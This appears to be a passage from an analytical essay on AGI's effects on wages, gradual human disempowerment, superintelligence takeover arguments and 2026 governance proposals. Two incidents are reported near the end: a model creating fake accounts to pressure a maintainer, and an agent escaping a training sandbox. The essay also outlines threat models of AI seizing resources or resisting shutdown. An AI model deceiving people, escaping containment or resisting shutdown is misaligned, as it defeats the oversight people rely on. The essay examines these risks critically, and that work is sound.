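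Fortune (2026) reported a comforting idea from Restrepo's paper, that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo calls this only a possibility, and the work would not necessarily be well paid. In his model, a job is not automated when so many people are willing to do it that their wages are below the cost of the computing that would replace them.

#### Why the two models disagree about wages

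Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. He proves this by imagining that a group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces things in the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so the outside economy must offer at least as much. Some workers could still earn less, because the proof covers only total wages.

Korinek and Suh's collapse seems to contradict this because their model has a different starting point. Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power and in which human skill is the only scarce input. A wage of 0.50 in Korinek and Suh's model would pass the same test, because workers without machines earn 0.50 there too. Workers' present wage of 1.40 depends on capital, and people who moved to the zone would have to take some with them. AGI raises the return on capital, so its owners would charge them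 more for it.

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That rise might not help tenants, who receive none of the income from land and have to pay rent. Farms, factories and houses all need resources that somebody owns, so Restrepo's result does not guarantee that ordinary workers would keep their present living standards.

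#### How quickly machines could multiply

The third premise is about quantity, and Restrepo's figures suggest that it is not yet true. He puts the capacity of the economy's computers at about 10²¹ calculations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. They could probably replace many more workers than that, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job. But if AGI appeared tomorrow and needed a lot of computing, machine time would be expensive and most people would keep their jobs until manufacturers had built more chips.

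In that case, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If chips are already plentiful and only the software is missing, wages can drop suddenly when a program learns to do the last task in a trade. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion*, a reply posted by the Federal Reserve in May 2026, calls this distinction an important part of the paper and describes the whole as a "possible — and radical — future". Both kinds of change seem likely, because chips are currently in short supply but a new model can be available to every customer on the day of its release.

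### Buyers who want a person

The fourth premise is already false for some purchases. Chess fans watch human players even though programs are stronger, and people may want a human priest to conduct a funeral. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and include judges, whom a society might require to be human. They find that wages could keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines can do everything.

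Human work might still support people even if buyers spent only a small share of their income on it. Workers currently receive about 60% of American income. If output grew tenfold and buyers spent 10% of their income on services that only people could provide, total wages would equal all of today's output, two-thirds more than workers receive now. For most workers to benefit, land and energy would still have to be affordable, and the work would have to be spread widely rather than the money going to a few hundred famous singers.

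Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so firm. He asks readers to imagine a therapist program that matches the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether they would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, enough computing can always make up for the missing human, so even a popular human service has a maximum price.

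He is more persuasive about medicine than about funerals or sport. Patients see a doctor mainly to get well, and many would switch to a machine that cured more people. Marathon spectators want to watch humans run, even if a machine could cover the distance faster. The economic outcome depends on how much people will spend on services they want humans to perform when machines provide everything else, which cannot be observed in any current market.

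### Horses and owners

Horses are the usual example of workers whom technology made obsolete. In the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. Motor vehicles later took over those short journeys, and the number of working horses fell steeply. Wages follow roughly the same pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, where machines raise wages until they can do almost everything, and then wages fall.

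Horses always had a comparative advantage in something, but they still lost their jobs. If a horse's work was worth $2 a day and its food and stable cost $3, its owner lost money by keeping it. A human worker could be in the same position if her wage fell below the cost of food and rent.

People, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them. For example, a bus driver's pension fund can buy shares in the company that makes the driverless bus. Optimists point out that people can also learn new occupations, but this is a weaker argument because an AGI could learn them too.

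In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines became able to do everything before anyone had built more of them, total income per worker would rise at once by 31%, from 2.14 to 2.80, but the wage would fall from 1.40 to 0.50. By these figures, a worker would need to own about 58% of the average amount of capital to break even. Wealth is so unequal in most countries that the typical household has much less than that.

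Korinek and Suh assume that one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so their paper shows how wages and output change but not who would become poor. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing its returns. Either would let people live without a wage, but they would depend on whoever set the payments.

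Falling wages would not automatically ruin companies too, although Stiefenhofer argues that they would because nobody could afford the companies' products. Every dollar of sales becomes income for someone, and if workers don't receive it, the owners of machines do. They might spend it on mansions, spacecraft or more machines instead of groceries. The economy could slump while production adjusted to their tastes, but it could also keep growing while many people had almost nothing to spend.

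### What the data show by late 2026

So far, the AI boom has probably increased employment in the United States. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated its effects by running the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), published in November, he finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6% and has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

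These figures measure spending on AI, not what AI does at work. Furman deliberately left out any gain in productivity (the amount workers produce per hour) and describes the signs of one as "debatable and not large". He also warns that his estimate comes from a single model and that the growth could disappear if share prices fell.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effects on the labour market "appear small and somewhat mixed". Most companies don't use AI intensively, or at all. Furman told Yicai in July that there were signs of disruption among young workers and in certain industries, but that it had not spread widely. Korinek and colleagues call the effects on the labour market "relatively muted" and say the evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations is mixed.

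#### The dispute about productivity

Economists disagree more about productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University believes that a productivity "liftoff" has begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He says companies first lose output while they learn to use a new technology and benefit later, so productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes that a technology boom explains recent productivity growth of about 2.5% a year. The apparent boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle, such as changes in how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. Mihov also rejected an "AI miracle" based on his calculations for 2024 and 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread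 of generative AI.

Furman takes a position in between. He told Yicai that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point in total. He thinks only about one company in ten has worked out how to get large gains from AI, which leaves plenty of room for growth. The evidence fits his view better than it fits a liftoff, but it would also fit the early part of a J-curve.

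#### What could happen by 2030

In a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues estimate how the American economy would change under three scenarios for AI progress, without assigning probabilities to them. By 2030, AI adds 1.6% to GDP in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario, though these expectations are not evidence of what will happen.

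In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five people in management, professional, sales and office occupations is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher, because the richer economy needs more of that work. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, which could eliminate construction workers' wage gains.

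Average wages rise in all three scenarios under the main assumptions, but Korinek and colleagues identify conditions in which they would fall. If automation saves companies little money, there is little gain to share, and if new machines are slow to build, the owners of existing ones can charge more for them. In the substantial scenario, wages would be 5.5% higher than without AI if the supply of machines had fully caught up with demand, but only 1.9% higher with a slower supply.

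Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the statistics for 2026 can't be used to tell them apart. They are even less informative about a fully capable AGI, because they describe companies that mostly make little use of AI and systems that still fail at most long projects. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do 80% of tasks and then plunge, and an economist would see no sign of the coming plunge in the wage data. A better warning would come from comparing a worker's wage with the cost of having a machine do the whole job without human help.

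## Whether humans would lose influence or be replaced

People who lost their wages to machines could still use their votes, and in some cases their property, to claim a share of what the machines produced, as long as governments still answered to voters and protected that property. There are two main arguments that these safeguards might fail. One is that institutions would slowly stop serving people because they no longer needed them. The other is that an AI far beyond human ability would take control suddenly, perhaps before most people had lost their jobs.

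### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. One reason they do is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because it has always existed.

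In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI can take over the work and thinking for which they need people.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that rely on AI, so those that hold back lose ground.
4. As the need for people shrinks, strikes, votes and protests lose much of their force.
5. Each loss of influence makes others more likely.
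6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to shape their future, or perhaps even to stay alive.

| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and buy the products | Labour, then decisions about hiring and investment |
| State | They pay taxes, fight and carry out orders | The tax base, policing, war and the drafting of laws |
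| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | Writing, teaching and companionship |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has hardly changed for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work.

Governments have a similar reason to look after their citizens. Suppose it costs a government $150,000 to educate a child, who then pays $400,000 more in tax over her life than she would have without schooling. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for her schooling. If a machine will do her job, the extra tax disappears and her schooling becomes a pure expense. A government that cared about children would still pay for it, but would no longer have a financial reason to. Soldiers and police can also check a government by refusing to fire on a crowd, but an automated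 army might have no one in it who could refuse.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its members tended to run out of them. Machines could keep spreading such an idea regardless of what it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading in this small example, but it shows that a pattern can pass from one machine to another without anyone intending it.

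In this account, people could lose influence even if nobody wanted that and every AI system followed its owner's instructions perfectly. A shipping company that waits for a manager to approve each decision loses customers to one that doesn't, so its managers have to let AI make the decisions or watch the company fail. The successful company can then spend some of its profits lobbying against rules that would slow automation, which makes it easier for the next company to automate.

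Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than before and reach a wider audience, yet have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Extinction could follow, since keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of resources.

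### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already depend less on their citizens because their countries live on oil or similar income. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their governments can pay the army and the leading families without taxing ordinary people, who then have less reason to demand a say and less tax money to withhold. In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have a similar effect. If it produced most of a country's income, powerful people would have little financial reason to invest in everyone else. The title adapts "resource curse", the economists' term for the poor record of many countries rich in natural resources.

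Norway is a counterexample. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has kept both its democracy and its good public services. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI revenue arrives. But every oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials. If AI and robots did those jobs, a government could need its citizens less than any oil state ever has.

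Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more concerned with the people who own the machines. An Oxford economist, he argues that debate about whether humans will control AI has neglected the question of who will control those humans. He describes three ways in which AGI could make the political effects of automation much worse:

- A few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and merge with the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access, much as a national strike would.
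- Owners no longer depend on workers, so they have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal income.
- People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, and human productivity collapses.

The collapse in skills would undermine the hope that people could fall back on their comparative advantage. A student who expects accountancy to disappear won't study it, even if the jobs would have lasted another fifteen years. Employers would then have to automate because they couldn't find accountants. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loop.

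Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely extreme that deserves attention because it would be so bad. He acknowledges that the concentration of the economy depends on how far the leading companies can stay ahead of cheaper rivals, so he treats competition policy as a critical tool. But owners could stop needing workers even in a competitive economy, and a thousand competing companies that needed no workers would have no more reason to pay for schools than a single company would.

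### Noticing, owning and voting

People might not notice such changes or stop them. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected an impact on their own jobs. Even people who saw the whole problem might find it hard to act, because each step towards automation would benefit whoever took it. Countries have cooperated against shared dangers before, as when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those chemicals had affordable substitutes. Agreeing to give up a large part of economic growth would be far harder.

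Owning shares in the machines would help, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would be enough. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is only partly alarming, because many of those families stayed rich for generations. A bigger problem is that property is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it, and a government that didn't need its citizens could change the rules.

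Politicians court retired people for their votes, but votes have the same weakness. When a defeated leader refuses to leave office, the result of the election depends on whether officials and soldiers obey it. They are usually citizens with families and votes of their own. Replacing them with machines that obeyed whoever held the access codes would remove that protection, unless the designers had built in obedience to the law.

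People might try to balance governments against companies, for example by having governments tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The income would replace lost wages, but it would make people dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that links between institutions can do harm as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes.

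### Loyal AI and earlier shocks

An AI that understood its user's interests could read every proposed law, negotiate with companies and warn the user when a policy would hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research into such "AI delegates", but they argue that making each AI loyal is not enough. A company's loyal AI will lobby for the company, and a rich person's AI may have a thousand times as much computing power as a poor person's.

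This reply depends on what loyalty means. Delegates would intensify the competition if they did only what their users asked from day to day, but if they also looked after their users' long-term interests, they would have good reason to negotiate an agreement that protected everyone's influence. They might be better at this than human diplomats. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore weaker if everyone has trustworthy delegates early, while people still have enough power to enforce the agreements their delegates make.

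Institutions have also survived great shocks, including the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced only narrow skills. Carvalho's account of that period suggests a stronger answer. He argues that governments built pensions, unemployment insurance and public healthcare largely to prevent socialist revolutions. If he is right, institutions adapted because it was dangerous to ignore workers, so their past success is poor evidence about a future without that danger.

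*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI development continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring riots, new governments or a collapse in investment, any of which might halt data centre construction. Such an interruption would be painful, but it might give people time to recover their influence.

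The early steps of the gradual argument are the best supported. History gives good reason to think governments treat people better when they need them, and it's hard to see why AI would be an exception. The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent is much weaker, because it requires that nearly everything be automated, including the army, and that every attempt to reverse course fail. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result, but the argument doesn't support such an exact figure.

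### From Good's machine to superintelligence

The argument that machines could suddenly displace humans begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane omit this condition when they summarize his argument, although the dispute about safety depends on whether it would be met.

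Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about people. It also argues that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paper clips would both do better with more computers and electricity, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. Either machine could therefore endanger people by taking resources or resisting shutdown, even if it was not hostile to them.

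In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than by writing its program line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives the AI aims that happened to accompany good behaviour in training. They compare it with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply none.

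The full argument needs six premises:

1. Developers build AI that can do AI research at least as well as the best people.
2. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the research gets harder.
3. Nothing stops the process before it produces superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence has aims that its developers did not intend.
5. Pursuing those aims would require it to disempower or kill people.
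6. People can't prevent it.

The argument depends on AI that can do AI research, which is not the same as AGI. A machine that matched the median adult at everything would be an AGI by several definitions, but it couldn't do AI research because the median adult can't. A system that did only AI research might start the process without being an AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) likewise argues that AI could threaten human survival without being generally intelligent or superintelligent.

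The number of premises makes certainty hard to justify. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, someone would need an average confidence of more than 99% across the premises. This calculation can also understate the risk, since splitting an argument into more steps can make any conclusion look unlikely, and it covers only one route to disaster. But even 2% would be a very high risk of everyone's death, so someone can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and still support strong precautions. In Katja Grace's survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to El Louadi and Ben Romdhane.

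### A sceptical test of the evidence

El Louadi (2025), who co-wrote that paper on humanity's obsolescence, published a much more sceptical one a few weeks later. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he compared the argument that self-improving AI would lead to a lethal superintelligence with the evidence from 2023 to 2025, and found no support for any step of it. Some of his conclusions are less convincing now than when he published them.

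| Finding in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current models are narrow | Overtaken: the best models can do expert work in many fields |
| AI does not improve itself in a sustained way without people | Still true, though AI now does much more of the research |
| Models show no strategic behaviour of their own | Partly overtaken by incidents during tests and training |
| Nobody has observed lethal misalignment | Still true |

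*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) reports that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. Dario Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, but METR's assessment of it also found that research there had probably accelerated. People still set the priorities, so this is not yet the process Good described. But it is a move in that direction, so El Louadi's claim that there has been none no longer holds.

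His finding about strategic behaviour needs a similar correction. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. These incidents show that a model can take deceptive or forbidden steps towards a goal without anyone telling it to, but they don't show that a model has lasting plans against people.

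El Louadi emphasizes that sixty years have passed since Good's paper without an intelligence explosion. This argument was weak even when he made it. Good's argument concerns a machine that is better than engineers at designing machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close. The lack of an explosion during that time is therefore not evidence about what such a machine would do.

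El Louadi also argues that returns on research are diminishing, because spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. A model that improves from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but makes 30% fewer mistakes. His stronger argument is that much of companies' progress has come from more computing power, since a process that depends on new chips can't run faster than factories can make them.

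El Louadi concludes that talk of extinction distracts people from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of power. Public attention is limited, and companies do benefit if people worry about science fiction while those companies buy up the world's computers. However, Carvalho treats concentrated power and lost work as possible causes of a catastrophe, as do Kulveit and colleagues, so worrying about future dangers need not distract from present ones. El Louadi's division between observed and speculative risks is also less clear than he suggests. He counts labour displacement as observed, citing more than 300 million jobs at risk, but that figure is a forecast, and AI's measured effects on employment were still small a year later.

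### The case for being replaced

Some people would welcome successors to humanity. Moravec thought of robots as our descendants, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we can give the future a much better world at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so. Artificial minds might live far better lives than people, without disease or depression, and use fewer resources. He concludes that we should leave the planet to them, even though this means arranging our own extinction.

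This view is less monstrous than it sounds, because a generation could choose not to have children and hand over to its artificial successors without anyone being killed. It also rests on an attractive principle, that a mind's happiness matters equally whether the mind runs on cells or chips. People who reject cruelty to animals because animals can suffer already accept something similar.

Critics can accept that principle and still reject the conclusion. There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, and digital minds might have no experiences at all. In that case, replacing people with billions of them would leave no one to enjoy anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom, who called a civilization that keeps growing after losing all consciousness a "Disneyland with no children". Until someone can rule this out, replacing people would risk everything of value on an unproven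 theory of consciousness.

People would also lose more than Shiller allows. Many want children, and want the languages, places and traditions they love to continue. A better life for a stranger's digital successor doesn't compensate them for losing these. It is also unclear why people would have to disappear for digital minds to flourish, since the two could share the planet or the digital minds could live elsewhere. Shiller can reply that every acre given to people could support more and happier artificial lives, but this will persuade only people who think we should maximize total happiness, regardless of who has it.

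Even someone convinced by Shiller has reason to oppose both routes to human displacement. He imagines people carefully choosing successors who would live good lives. Competition between companies would instead select machines for their profitability, and a superintelligence with accidental aims might fill the world with equipment that felt nothing.

### Limits and waiting periods

The most prominent proposal of late 2026 came from OpenAI, which was trying to build superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they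 would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People who couldn't follow a machine's reasoning would have to take its advice on trust, even if its aims were good. Their argument therefore depends less on the premise about unintended aims.

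OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is precise and easy to measure, and unlike an exam score, it doesn't stop at full marks.

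Perplexity is much less suitable for comparing machines with people. Language models have predicted the next word better than people for years, including models that nobody would call superintelligent. Perplexity also doesn't measure the effect of the harness, the software surrounding the model. OpenAI's engineers nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in that software, which would have left its perplexity unchanged. The plan to set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do makes more sense, because it is more directly related to the danger. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

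In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to choose the bounds for AI systems democratically, but said that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a process for this. Three years later, the company still says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

#### Slowing down self-improvement

Anthropic proposes limiting how fast AI is developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic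 has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

As a first step towards a speed limit on AI, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

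An intelligence explosion needs each generation of AI to arrive faster than the last, and a fixed wait sets a minimum time between generations. If every generation needed the help of the one before, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. Twenty-six would still be far too many for people to study properly. Developers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so research wouldn't stop.

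The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. If self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude, he says, the waits would add only 84 days. His criticism of the number is fair, but whether one company should stop depends on whether others would stop too, which is why Amodei wants a law and Altman wants a shared standard.

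For now, the United States relies on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms are much less demanding than the conditional ban on superintelligence proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

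#### Protecting human influence

A limit on superintelligence would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which requires only machines that are about as good as people and cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict AI systems from owning property, and tax AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. They also suggest making elections and public consultation faster and more representative, so that voters can keep up with automated institutions.

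Kulveit and colleagues would also track the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures could show a loss of influence while average incomes were still rising. Choosing a danger level would be hard because nobody knows how much human participation is needed to keep a government responsive.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes most limits on AI's influence as likely stopgaps and acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence. Every rule that keeps people involved reduces the profit from automation, so companies will try hardest to get around the rules that cost them the most. Governments also have a financial reason to avoid such rules. If some countries gave up income from AI to protect their citizens' influence and others did not,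 the countries with the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens had the least influence.
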